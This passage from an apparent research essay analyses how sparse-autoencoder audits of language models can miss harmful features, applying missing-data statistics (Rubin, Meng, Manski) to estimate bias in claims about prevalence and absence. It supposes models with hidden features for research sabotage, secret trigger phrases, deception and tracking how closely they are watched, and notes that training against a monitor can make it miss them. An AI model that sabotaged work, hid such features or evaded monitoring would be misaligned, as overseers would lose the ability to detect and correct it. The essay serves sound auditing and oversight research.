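A claim that harmful features are absent depends only on a, the chance that the audit examines any given harmful feature. In this example, when a is a fifth of b, the same chance for a harmless feature, a is about 4%. The audit would then miss any given harmful feature 96% of the time, however many harmless ones it examined.

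### Rarity

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues tested the completeness of their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet by searching them for concepts the model clearly knew. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on its last token. The model wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically identified the concept. Claude could list all the London boroughs, and tens of streets in many of them, but in the dictionary of 34 million latents, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

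They then took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four groups (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in text like the dictionary's training data. Common concepts nearly always had a latent, and rare ones usually didn't. The chance of having one passed 50% at a frequency slightly below 1/n, where n is the number of latents that ever became active. The largest dictionary had about 12 million of those, so a concept had to appear roughly once in 12 million tokens to have an even chance of a latent. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion active latents to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

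The counts were rough, since a search for "lead" matches the verb as well as the metal. The SAE's training text also resembled Claude's, so the test can't show whether the rare concepts were too scarce in the SAE's data or in Claude's. A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. Latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, but an auditor searching the labels for "New York City" would find neither.

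Two months later, Chris Olah of Anthropic roughly estimated how many features were missing. A dictionary with 13 million working latents had some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops there and could answer questions about street intersections. If each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places, each with its own feature, there would be at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer. Olah compared them to dark matter and thought that features below some frequency might be impossible to find without a breakthrough. He inferred this from what Claude knows rather than by counting features, and Claude might answer a question about an intersection by combining several more common features.

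SAE training favours common features partly because a dictionary has limited room, and a common feature adds more to the variance than an equally strong rare one. Rare features also take longer to learn. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that for an isolated feature, the average update to its latent's direction is proportional to the fraction of tokens on which the feature is active. Under the simplest training rule, if a feature active on 1% of tokens takes 1,000 steps to learn, one active on one token in a million takes 10 million. Most SAE developers use Adam, which narrows the gap, but in a simplified analysis the rarer feature still takes at least 100 times as long.

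Researchers can test directly which features an SAE misses by using artificial data, where the full list of features is known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) combined 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with frequencies from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, and gave each SAE the same number of latents as there were features. The SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while the other three types still recovered almost none. Unequal frequencies therefore explain most of what TopK missed, but the other types must have another problem.

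Song and colleagues measured how an SAE with too few latents divides them among groups of features. The number of latents for a group rose with roughly the 1.4th power of its frequency, so a group ten times as common got about 25 times as many latents. When they compared two SAEs trained on the language model Pythia-160M, the average similarity between matched latents was 0.51 for the rarest and 0.96 for the most common. Those two groups contained only 127 and 33 latents, but the similarity also rose steadily in between.

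Better training may remove some of this bias. Vafaii and colleagues developed a method called BeFOND, which rescales the updates to compensate for rarity. They tested it on artificial data from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which include correlated and nested features. Of the methods they compared, BeFOND was the best at detecting the rarest quarter of the 16,384 features. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, a dictionary trained with BeFOND on about 6 million tokens matched a published one trained on 8 billion at detecting concepts with single latents. BeFOND needs more computation per token, though, and no method can learn a feature that never occurs in the training text.

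An audit that misses rare features makes a model look safer than it is if harmful features are rarer than harmless ones in the dictionary's training text. The features behind the behaviour auditors worry about most, such as sabotaging research or obeying a secret trigger phrase, seem likely to be rarer. But a model might also cause harm using common features, such as those it uses to write about villains.

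### Form

An SAE works best when a feature is a single direction, is usually inactive, and doesn't depend too closely on other features. Many features may not meet these conditions.

Suppose a model represents mathematics by the direction (1, 0) and algebra by (0, 1), and algebra comes up only in mathematical texts. On a text about algebra, both features have strength 1, so the activation is (1, 1). Two latents that match the features would reproduce it with a total strength of 2, while a single latent with direction (0.71, 0.71) would do so with a strength of 1.41. Training penalizes total strength, so it favours the combined latent, and the latent for mathematics does not activate on algebra. Researchers call this absorption. Similarly, a latent labelled "deception" might not activate on deception about test results because a more specific latent activates instead.

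*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives a general version of this result, which is that no latent in an optimal dictionary is active only when another is active. The same theory explains why some features stay entirely in the reconstruction error.

However, real SAEs may not reach the optimum. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data in which some features systematically occur together. None merged features as the theory predicts for the simplest case, but none recovered all the true features either. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, yet the closest latent to a true feature typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7, and about ten times too many latents were active. The experiment covered only 10 of 165 planned combinations of settings, but it shows that an auditor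 can't rely on the theory to predict which features an SAE will lose, or on good reconstruction to show that it has lost none.

Dense features, which are active on a large share of tokens, are awkward because a latent's strength can't be negative. A quantity that varies in both directions, such as a text's formality, therefore needs two latents pointing in opposite directions. Dorrell attributes such pairs to the training objective. The paired latents are probably also hard to label, because half of all texts may activate each one.

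Other features may take up several dimensions. Olah gives the example of days of the week. If a model represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, it may store the days as a continuous loop instead of seven separate features. Every point on the loop is then a different direction, and no finite dictionary can include them all. If the loop is a circle and one latent is active at a time, four evenly spaced latents leave up to 50% of the squared length unexplained, and twelve leave up to 7%. It might be hard to tell from the labels of the twelve latents that they belong to a loop. A model could similarly store its estimate of how closely people are watching it, and an auditor who examined one or two of the latents might not recognize it.

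No one has shown that harmful features take awkward forms more often than harmless ones, so the effect on a prevalence claim is unknown. An absence claim is weaker either way, because the dictionary may contain no single latent that would refute it.

### Place

Templeton and colleagues read the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected to find abstract features there. They chose the residual stream partly because it has fewer dimensions than the feedforward layers, so an SAE takes less compute to train and run. Both reasons are sensible, but the choice of layer can affect the results. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) searched Google's Gemma 2 for latents that indicate whether a question has an answer. The latents they selected at layer 31 worked well on equations that sometimes lacked a variable, while those they selected at layer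 20 did considerably worse. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to repeat Anthropic's results on Llama 3.1 in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, and found that the effect of strengthening a latent also depended on the layer.

Even an audit that covers every layer can leave out how the model directs its attention, as in the "Aunt Sally" example. Researchers treated attention patterns as fixed in the first attribution graphs. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this made the graphs useless for many prompts. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the original graph traced the answer to the list of options but didn't show why the model attended to B instead of A or C.

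Kamath and colleagues filled in much of this gap by splitting up the attention scores. Before the scores at different tokens compete, each is a product of two activations, x₁ᵀWx₂, where W is a fixed table of numbers that belongs to one attention head. Replacing both activations with their sums of latents turns the score into a sum over pairs:

score = sum over all i and j of fᵢ(x₁) fⱼ(x₂) × vᵢᵀWvⱼ + terms for the constants and errors

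If 300 latents are active at each token, there are 90,000 pairs of latents between any two tokens, and researchers look at the largest. For a question about the war, they found features that represent a correct answer on the option "1945". They tested this explanation by weakening those features on the right option and adding them to the wrong ones.

A model attends to one token partly because it doesn't attend to others, and researchers still have to search by hand for the features that reduced the other tokens' scores. The method also leaves the error terms unexplained.

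Missing attention information matters most for a claim that certain features account for a behaviour. If a harmful response depends on attending to a trigger phrase, a graph without this information could include every relevant feature and still not show why the phrase matters. It is unclear which way the missing information would bias a claim about prevalence, if at all. Auditors know which layers and components they have read, so they can report this limit exactly.

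### Data

A dictionary is more likely to include a concept that occurs often in the dictionary's own training text. Suppose a disease comes up once in a million tokens of web text and once in 10,000 tokens of medical exams. By the rule of thumb from Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary with 16,000 working latents probably has a latent for the disease if its developers trained it on the exams, but probably not if they trained it on the web text.

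O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby tested this idea in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (August 2025). They trained SAEs on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, and compared them with Gemma Scope dictionaries, which Google trained on general text. The medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance. Their error was also harder to predict with a linear map, which suggests that they left out fewer ordinary features.

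The latents also differed in subject. Examples from the medical SAEs included infectious mononucleosis and fractures of the femur, while the general dictionary's examples on medical text included the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an". Part of the improvement may have come from the uniform layout of the medical examples, which left fewer patterns to learn. A medical SAE would presumably do worse on other subjects, so an auditor might need several specialized dictionaries.

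O'Neill and colleagues cite an example closer to safety, a 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues in which SAEs trained on chats had features for refusing a request but SAEs trained on general text did not. An auditor who used only the SAEs trained on general text could have concluded that the model had no such features, even though it regularly refused requests.

Transcripts of AI agents, with their tool calls and error logs, often look even less like web pages than chats do. Dorrell's theory gives conditions for an optimal dictionary, which real SAEs meet on their own training data but increasingly fail as the test data become less like that data. Failing these conditions on agent transcripts is therefore a possible warning sign. An auditor can also compare the reconstruction error on agent transcripts with the error on general text.

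This mechanism probably makes models look safer than they are, since much of the harm auditors worry about would happen in chats or agent work. The bias should be smaller when the developer trains the dictionary on the kind of transcripts the auditor wants to draw conclusions about.

### Labelling

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warns that naming latents after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security. It points out that the bridge is irrelevant most of the time that the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent is active. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) similarly criticizes automated descriptions of neurons for usually assuming that each neuron stands for a single concept. An auditor who relies on such labels could overlook a harmful use, as with the "musicians" latent that also responded to danger.

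A clear label may not show that the SAE has discovered something about the model. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs whose latents had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with random starting directions. On an automated interpretability test, these partly random SAEs scored about 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. The constraint leaves some room for learning, since up to 36% of a direction's squared length can lie at right angles to the starting direction. But the difference should have been larger if a high score required finding the model's own features.

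For safety work, it matters more whether a latent is inactive when its concept is present. A latent's sensitivity is the probability that it is active on a text that contains the concept. In July 2024, Anthropic's researchers had Claude rate 160,000 text snippets for their relevance to several concepts. They tested three latents that *Scaling Monosemanticity* had used as examples and found them inactive on most of the relevant snippets. The brain science latent, for example, was inactive on a passage about scars that stop nerve fibres from growing. For tourist attractions, a different latent was active on every snippet with a relevance of 9 or 10 out of 10, so the SAE contained the information. But for some clear cases of the other concepts, the researchers couldn't find a set of interpretable latents that covered them.

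A larger study followed in September 2025. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided labels altogether, because a latent can seem insensitive when its label is merely too broad. For each latent, their method worked as follows:

- they collected 15 passages that activated it from a sample of 2 million tokens;
- a language model wrote ten new passages with the same properties;
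- the sensitivity score was the share of new passages that activated the latent.

In a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents, 82 of 1,347 clearly interpretable latents had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. People who didn't know which passages were which then compared real activating passages with 62 new passages that had failed to activate their latent. They rated 79% of these failures as indistinguishable from the real examples, close to the 83% for new passages that did activate the latent, so the new passages were mostly fair tests.

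On this evidence, only about 6% of clearly interpretable latents are unreliable, but the sample excluded many difficult cases. Tian and colleagues needed 15 examples per latent, which ruled out rare ones, and they dropped latents that didn't respond to shortened passages. For dictionaries with a million latents, these two filters removed about 79% of the sample. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Auditors who use a larger dictionary to find rarer features may therefore get less reliable latents.

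How much low sensitivity matters depends on whether the misses are random. If a latent independently misses half of all deceptive passages, it still has a 99.9% chance of being active on at least one of ten. But absorption can make it miss one kind of passage every time, so it could miss all ten if they are of that kind. Both kinds of miss tend to make a model look safer than it is.

### Search

Auditors tend to look up labels that match a worry they already have. In a prevalence claim, this usually makes the model look worse than it is, because auditors are more likely to open a latent labelled "deception" than one about punctuation. It can also hide the effect of rarity on which features have latents. Suppose harmful features are half as likely as harmless ones to have a latent, but auditors are four times as likely to open a harmful latent. A harmful feature is then twice as likely to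 be examined as a harmless one, so the examined features overstate the ratio of harmful to harmless features by a factor of two, even though the search cannot find any harmful feature without a latent.

Heindrich and colleagues' experiment shows how a search can miss latents that exist. They selected latents using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, some of which don't contain the answer. The best latents at layer 31 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD, compared with about 90% for a linear probe, but their accuracy on other kinds of question varied widely. Layer 20 had good latents for equations, yes-or-no questions and questions about celebrities, but the search on SQuAD hadn't selected them. Similarly, an auditor who looks for deception using examples of false statements could miss latents for misleading someone with true statements.

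Searching for known worries also gives up one of the main advantages of an SAE. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that SAEs are most useful for finding concepts nobody specified in advance. They cite a comparison across 113 classification tasks in which SAE-based classifiers did not beat simple classifiers trained directly on the activations. But somebody has to name the concept before training a simple classifier, whereas an SAE can list concepts that predict some outcome. For example, an auditor could check which latents are unusually active whenever a model breaks a rule, without guessing the reason. This would reduce the bias towards familiar dangers, but only for features that have a latent.

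### The mechanisms compared

Finally, training a model against a monitor can cause the monitor to miss what it was built to detect, which would make the model look safer than it is.

An auditor can try to correct for a mechanism by recording the trait that kept features out of the audit, such as how rare they are. In the table, "safer" means the model looks safer than it is, and "worse" means it looks less safe than it is.

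| Mechanism | Evidence | Likely direction of bias | Can the auditor record the trait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity | Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of London boroughs | Safer, if harmful features are rarer | Partly: the frequency of latents, but not of features without one |
| Form | None of Plascencia's 200 SAEs recovered the full list of features | Unknown for prevalence; absence claims become weaker | Rarely, because the shape of a missing feature is unknown |
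| Place | Kamath and colleagues describe attribution graphs that don't explain attention | Unknown for prevalence; explanations look more complete than they are | Yes: the layers and components read |
| Data | O'Neill and colleagues explained 15% to 20% more variance with medical SAEs | Safer for chats and agent work | Partly: the type of text and its reconstruction error |
| Labelling | Tian and colleagues found a sensitivity of 0.5 or less in 82 of 1,347 interpretable latents | Safer | Partly: the sensitivity of latents that are common enough to test |
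| Search | Heindrich and colleagues missed good latents by searching with one type of question | Worse for the harms searched for, safer for others | Yes: the search terms and the latents opened |
| Training pressure | A general argument | Safer | Partly: whether the developer trained against a monitor, but not what moved |

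## When can findings about examined features be extended to the rest?

If auditors have recorded the trait that kept features out of an audit, they can often correct for it. But if harmful features are harder to examine for a reason nobody recorded, the same correction gives a wrong answer, and auditors can't detect the mistake from the audit's results alone. Survey statisticians use this distinction to classify missing data.

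### Three kinds of missingness

In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst may ignore the process that caused some data to go missing. Statisticians now distinguish three cases that build on his conditions. As before, R is 1 if the auditors examine a feature, and Y is 1 if the feature is harmful. X stands for traits the auditors have recorded for every feature, such as how often it is active.

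- **Missing completely at random:** P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1). Every feature has the same chance of examination. If auditors drew 20,000 of the 100,000 features by lottery, a feature for French recipes and a feature for deceiving users would each have a 20% chance.
- **Missing at random:** P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X). The chance may depend on recorded traits, but among features with the same traits it doesn't depend on harm. Suppose auditors examine 60% of common features and 10% of rare ones, by lottery within each group. A rare feature for hiding test results then has a low chance, but so does an equally rare feature for a species of lichen.
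- **Missing not at random:** P(R = 1 | X, Y) still depends on Y. Two features might be equally common, lie in the same layer and have equally clear labels, yet the auditors overlook the harmful one more often because training against a monitor has changed its form.

The classification depends on what X includes. If the auditors in the lichen example had not recorded how common each feature was, and harmful features were mostly rare, the data from the same audit would be missing not at random.

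### Two models with identical audit results

Auditors can refute the claim that features are missing completely at random by comparing the recorded traits of examined and unexamined features. This comparison can't test the weaker claim that they are missing at random.

| Group | Features | Examined | Harmful among the examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 20,000 | 12,000 | 12 (0.1%) |
| Rare | 80,000 | 8,000 | 28 (0.35%) |

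In model A, the unexamined features in each group are harmful as often as the examined ones. The unexamined features therefore include 8 harmful common ones and 252 harmful rare ones, which with the 40 harmful features already examined makes 300. In model B, the unexamined features include 8 harmful common ones and 952 harmful rare ones, which brings the total to 1,000. Features are missing at random in model A but not in model B, because the audit of model B examined only about 3% of the harmful rare features but 10% of the harmless rare ones.

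For any model in which missingness depends on the unseen values, statisticians can construct another that satisfies missing at random and fits the observed data equally well. The auditors therefore can't tell from their table alone which model is correct, however they analyze it. Tests that seem to separate the two rely on a further assumption about the unseen values, for example that they follow a bell curve. The case for missing at random has to rest on how the auditors chose features, or on new data about the unexamined ones.

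### Coverage is a poor measure of bias

It is tempting to judge an audit by how much it covered. The error in the estimated share is

share among examined − share in the model = (1 − f) × (share among examined − share among unexamined)

where f is the fraction of features examined. Low coverage leaves room for a large error, but there is no error if the two groups are alike, and even high coverage leaves an error if they differ enough.

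In surveys, the response rate alone is a poor guide to bias. Groves and Peytcheva's 2008 compilation of 59 specialized studies, as described in a US National Academies report, found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the measured bias. Survey organizations therefore cannot rely on reducing bias simply by spending more on getting answers.

More coverage can make an estimate worse. Suppose the auditors in the example then examine the remaining 8,000 common features, which are the easiest to label, and find 8 harmful ones. Coverage rises from 20% to 28%, but the harmful share among examined features falls from 0.2% to 0.17%. The true share is 0.3% in model A and 1% in model B, so the estimate is now less accurate for both.

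### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, separated the error into three factors:

error = correlation(R, Y) × √((1 − f)/f) × sd(Y)

The average of Y among examined features is the average of RY over all features, divided by f. Subtracting the average of Y over all features leaves the covariance of R and Y, divided by f. That covariance is the correlation of R and Y times their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), which gives the formula.

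The identity is exact regardless of how the auditors chose which features to examine, provided they judged those features correctly. The first factor, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, measures how strongly selection is related to harmfulness. The second depends only on coverage, and the third measures how much the features vary in harmfulness.

In model B, 1% of all features are harmful, while the audit found 0.2%.

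- The error is 0.002 − 0.01 = −0.008.
- With f = 0.2, the coverage factor is √(0.8/0.2) = 2.
- The standard deviation of Y is √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.0995.
- The correlation is therefore −0.008 ÷ (2 × 0.0995), or about −0.04.

If 1% of a model's features are harmful and an audit examines 20% of all features, a correlation of −0.04 between being examined and being harmful makes harmful features look five times rarer than they are. The audit has then examined about 4% of the harmful features and about 20% of the harmless ones. This is a strong bias, although a correlation of −0.04 is tiny by the usual standards. Meng warns against judging the size of such correlations by intuition, because they have narrow limits when an outcome is rare. In this example, the correlation can't go below about −0.05, which it reaches when the audit examines no harmful features.

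The identity also shows how many randomly chosen features would have given an equally accurate estimate. That number is approximately

f ÷ ((1 − f) × correlation²)

which is about 155 for model B. The 20,000 examined features thus estimate the harmful share no better than a random sample of 155. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, which assumes random selection, would give 0.14% to 0.26%, far from the true 1%. Examining more features in the same biased way would make this interval narrower without moving it to the right place. In Meng's words, "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves".

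This comparison concerns only the accuracy of the estimated share. A random sample of 155 features would have about a 21% chance of containing no harmful features, while the biased audit found 40 harmful features that researchers can study and perhaps remove.

Meng applied the identity to the 2016 US presidential election. Using a large election survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. At that correlation, the answers of 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, are as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

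Meng could calculate the correlation only because the election revealed the true result. A sample contains no direct information about the correlation, since R is 1 for everyone in the sample. Meng suggests using correlations from past elections to judge how wrong a future poll might be. Auditors could do something similar with models in which researchers have planted harmful features and so know the truth, provided that planted features are about as hard to find as natural ones.

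The identity covers averages, so it applies to prevalence claims. An absence claim is the claim that the maximum value of Y in the model is zero, and Meng described extending the identity to maximums as an open problem.

### Large surveys that missed the vaccination rate

During the Covid-19 pandemic, several surveys asked American adults whether they had received a first dose of vaccine, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) kept an official count of first doses. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three of these surveys with the CDC's count.

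| Survey | Typical responses | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 percentage points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 percentage points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | 4.2 percentage points |

The official count may be wrong, and if it was off by 5%, the Facebook survey's error was between 14 and 20 percentage points. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April the survey's 250,000 weekly responses gave a less accurate estimate than would be expected from a random sample of 10 people.

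The smallest survey did better mainly because of how it recruited people. Axios–Ipsos used a panel recruited through a random sample of postal addresses, and the panel's managers gave tablets and internet access to members who had none. A small sample does not make a survey accurate by itself, since two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the official figure.

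Each survey gave extra weight to underrepresented groups, but this did not remove the error. The Facebook survey adjusted for age and gender but not for education, and people without a college degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 points. The Census survey did adjust for education and race, but its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. When Bradley and colleagues weighted one March wave of the Axios–Ipsos survey only by age and gender, as the Facebook survey did, it overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey at about the same time. Most of the gap between those two surveys must therefore have come from something other than the choice of weights.

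The errors of the two large surveys also grew from a few percentage points in January to 14 and 17 in May, so the surveys exaggerated the rise in vaccination. Audits that compare stages of training can likewise misjudge a change if their errors differ between stages. Suppose an audit examines 4% of harmful features and 20% of harmless ones at each of two checkpoints, and the number of harmful features rises from 100 to 1,000. The auditors find 4 and then 40, so they get the tenfold increase right even though both totals are far too low. But if training also makes harmful features harder to find, so that the audit examines 20% of them at the first checkpoint and 2% at the second, the auditors find 20 both times and see no change.

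### Weighting by recorded traits

If features are missing at random, auditors can correct the estimate by giving each examined feature a weight of

1 ÷ P(R = 1 | X)

In the example, auditors examined 60% of the common features and 10% of the rare ones, so each examined common feature represents 1.67 features and each examined rare feature represents 10. The 12 harmful common features therefore represent 20, and the 28 harmful rare ones represent 280. The estimated total is 300 harmful features, or 0.3% of all features, compared with 0.2% without weighting.

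This is exactly right for model A. For model B, where the true share is 1%, weighting reduces the error only from 0.8 to 0.7 percentage points. Rarity explains a little of what the audit missed in model B, and the rest comes from something the auditors did not record.

Auditors could include other traits in the weights, such as a feature's layer and the quality of its label. *MCAR, MAR, MNAR*, a textbook chapter on missing data, recommends including any variable that could be related to the chance of being missing, since this makes the missing-at-random assumption more plausible. Auditors would therefore need to log which labels they searched for, which latents they opened and why they gave up on others. However, a recorded trait can be a poor substitute for the trait it stands in for. A latent's firing frequency may differ from that of the feature it is supposed to match. An automated label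 score may also be only weakly related to whether auditors can recognize harm, since Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random dictionaries scored nearly as well as ordinary ones.

Adding traits also leaves fewer examined features in each group. Five bands of frequency, 20 layers and four grades of label quality make 400 groups, with an average of only 50 examined features each. If the whole audit found 40 harmful features, at least 360 groups would have none among their examined features. Auditors would probably have to use a statistical model to estimate each feature's chance of being examined, and when that chance is small, a small error in it has a large effect on the result. A harmful feature with an estimated chance of 0.1% counts as 1,000 harmful features, which adds a percentage point to the estimated share of harmful features. If its true chance was 0.2%, it should have counted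 as only 500.

Unequal weights have a cost even when they are correct. Meng extends the identity to weighted estimates by replacing R with R times the weight and changing the middle factor to

√((1 − f + CV²)/f)

where CV is the standard deviation of the weights among examined features divided by their average. In the example this factor rises from 2 to about 2.7. Weighting therefore improves the estimate only if it reduces the correlation by more than about a quarter. It reduces the correlation to zero in model A but only by about 35% in model B, which is why it helps so little there.

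### Kinds of feature that nobody examines

Weighting cannot account for features that had no chance of being examined, because the formula would divide by zero. Suppose that 15,000 of the 80,000 rare features in the example have no latent. The 8,000 examined rare features then represent only the 65,000 that have a latent, so each counts for about 8.1 instead of 10. The weighted estimate becomes about 248 harmful features among the 85,000 that the audit could have examined.

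The audit provides no estimate of how many of the other 15,000 features are harmful. If they are harmful at the same rate as the other rare features, they add about 52 and the total is again 300. If 5% of them are harmful, they add 750, and the model has nearly 1,000 harmful features even though the weighting was correct for all the features the audit could reach.

Statisticians call the missing condition overlap, which requires every kind of unit to have some chance of selection. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) covers trimming and outcome modelling as two ways to cope with limited overlap. For an audit, trimming would mean limiting the conclusion to the 85,000 reachable features, which is honest but may not tell a developer what they need to know. Outcome modelling would mean using recorded traits to predict harm from features unlike any the auditors examined. Its accuracy depends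 on whether the relationship between traits and harm also holds for those features. Even this method is difficult to apply to features without a latent, because their traits are usually unknown.

### Comparing easy features with difficult ones

The missing-at-random assumption can't be tested, but auditors can look for signs that it is badly wrong. Survey researchers compare people who answer at once with people who answer only after many reminders. If late respondents differ from early ones, people who never answer may differ even more.

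Auditors could make the same comparison by recording how much effort each interpretation took. Imagine that the 20,000 examined features divide as follows.

| Effort needed | Features | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| An automated label was enough | 15,000 | 15 (0.1%) |
| A second automated pass | 4,000 | 13 (0.33%) |
| Several hours of work by a person | 1,000 | 12 (1.2%) |

The share of features that are harmful rises steeply with the effort needed to examine them. If the 80,000 unexamined features resemble the most difficult group, 960 of them are harmful, and the share in the whole model is 1% instead of 0.2%. This estimate depends on only 12 harmful features, so by chance alone the number in the unexamined part could be from about 500 to 1,700. The comparison is still useful as a warning, and it takes little extra work if the auditors record effort as they go.

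Late respondents can reveal a great deal about a group that was nearly absent from the data. The statistician Patrick Ball worked with South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which collected statements about violence under apartheid. Ball recounts in *Who Is Missing From the Data?* that Inkatha Freedom Party leaders at first discouraged their supporters from giving statements. Large numbers came forward only in the commission's last weeks, after senior commissioners warned that people without statements would not be eligible for compensation. Party members eventually gave over 8,000 statements, more than a third of the total. An analyst who had stopped a few months earlier would have had a much less complete record of the conflict.

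Latents that took hours to interpret may be a poor guide to features that have no latent. Similarly, the late statements to the commission could not represent everyone who had not taken part. Some parties, including the Pan-African Congress, never encouraged their members to participate, and Ball wondered how their accounts would have changed the commission's conclusions.

Effort may also affect the quality of the answers. Olson, Feng and Witt noted in *When do nonresponse follow-ups improve or reduce data quality?* (2008) that survey researchers had worried for at least four decades about whether people recruited with extraordinary effort give worse answers, and had not settled the question. An auditor who has spent hours on a confusing latent might likewise accept a wrong interpretation. Auditors may also spend longest on latents that already look suspicious, which would make the harmful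 share rise with effort even if difficulty and harm were unrelated. They can avoid this by deciding how much effort to spend before they look at the labels.

### Does the reconstruction error act like noise?

Comparing features by the effort needed to interpret them covers only features that auditors eventually interpreted. The SAE also fails to reproduce part of the activations, and researchers can test whether this error affects the model as random noise of the same size would. If it did, that would be some evidence that the error contains little that the model uses.

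Engels and colleagues describe a test that Gurnee published in 2024. For activations in GPT-2 small, it worked as follows:

- replace an activation with its SAE reconstruction and measure how much the probabilities of the next token change;
- replace the same activation with a random point that is just as far from the original, and measure the change again;
- compare the average changes over 2 million tokens.

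Gurnee measured the change by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. In the residual stream, the SAE reconstructions caused about 2.2 to 4.5 times as much change as the random points. Shrinkage did not explain the difference, which remained when Gurnee replaced the activation at only one token. The ratio was lower for the outputs of attention layers, between 0.9 and 1.7. Gurnee called the SAE errors "pathological" and suggested that the dictionaries might be missing important parts of what the model had learned.

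Two follow-up studies in 2024, by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim, changed the interpretation of this effect. According to Engels and colleagues, they found that it disappears when an activation is moved along the difference between two randomly chosen activations instead of in an arbitrary direction.

A likely explanation is that most arbitrary directions hardly affect the model's output. Each activation in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that the activations vary almost entirely within 50 dimensions. An arbitrary direction then has on average only 50/768, or about 7%, of its squared length in those 50 dimensions. The difference between two real activations lies almost entirely within them, so a change of the same size along that difference affects the output much more.

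The follow-up studies therefore weaken the claim that SAE errors are unusually damaging, but they don't show that the errors are meaningless. An error that changes the output as much as a step from one real activation towards another does could easily contain information that the model uses.

Engels and colleagues used a linear probe to predict the squared size of the SAE's error from the activation. Outside the first and last few layers, the probe explained roughly 80% to 95% of the variation. The SAE therefore does worse on some kinds of content than on others, so the unread part is unlikely to be missing completely at random. Auditors can't tell from this result whether the error is larger for harmful content than for harmless content with the same recorded traits.

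An auditor could run both versions of the noise test on transcripts where the model refuses a request or breaks a rule. If the reconstruction changed the model's decision more often than equally large steps between real activations did, the dictionary would probably be missing something the decision depends on. The opposite result would be weaker evidence, because a harmful feature that stays inactive on those transcripts can't affect the test.

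## What can be concluded without assuming anything about the rest?

Auditors who don't want to assume that features are missing at random can instead calculate the lowest and highest possible values of the harmful share, whatever the unexamined features turn out to be. These worst-case bounds are safe but very wide, so much of the work on them involves narrowing them with defensible assumptions.

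### Worst-case bounds on a share

The economist Charles Manski began the formal analysis of such bounds in 1989. The derivation splits the population into the part the investigator sees and the part the investigator doesn't see:

P(Y = 1) = P(Y = 1 | R = 1) × P(R = 1) + P(Y = 1 | R = 0) × P(R = 0)

An audit reveals everything on the right except P(Y = 1 | R = 0), the harmful share among unexamined features, which the running example calls q. Since q is a share, it can't be below 0 or above 1. Putting in those two values gives

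P(Y = 1 | R = 1) × P(R = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1 | R = 1) × P(R = 1) + P(R = 0)

In the invented audit, the auditors examined 20% of the model's 100,000 features and judged 0.2% of the examined features to be harmful. The harmful share in the whole model is therefore between 0.04% and 80.04%. This interval is 80 percentage points wide, which equals the unexamined share. Nobody can narrow it using the audit's results alone, because they are consistent with any number of harmful features from 40 to 80,040.

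Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that a confidence interval measures something different from worst-case bounds. The interval shrinks as a sample grows, but the bounds need not, because a larger sample also contains more missing answers. If 30% of households never reply, the bounds are 30 points wide whether the surveyor writes to a thousand households or a million.

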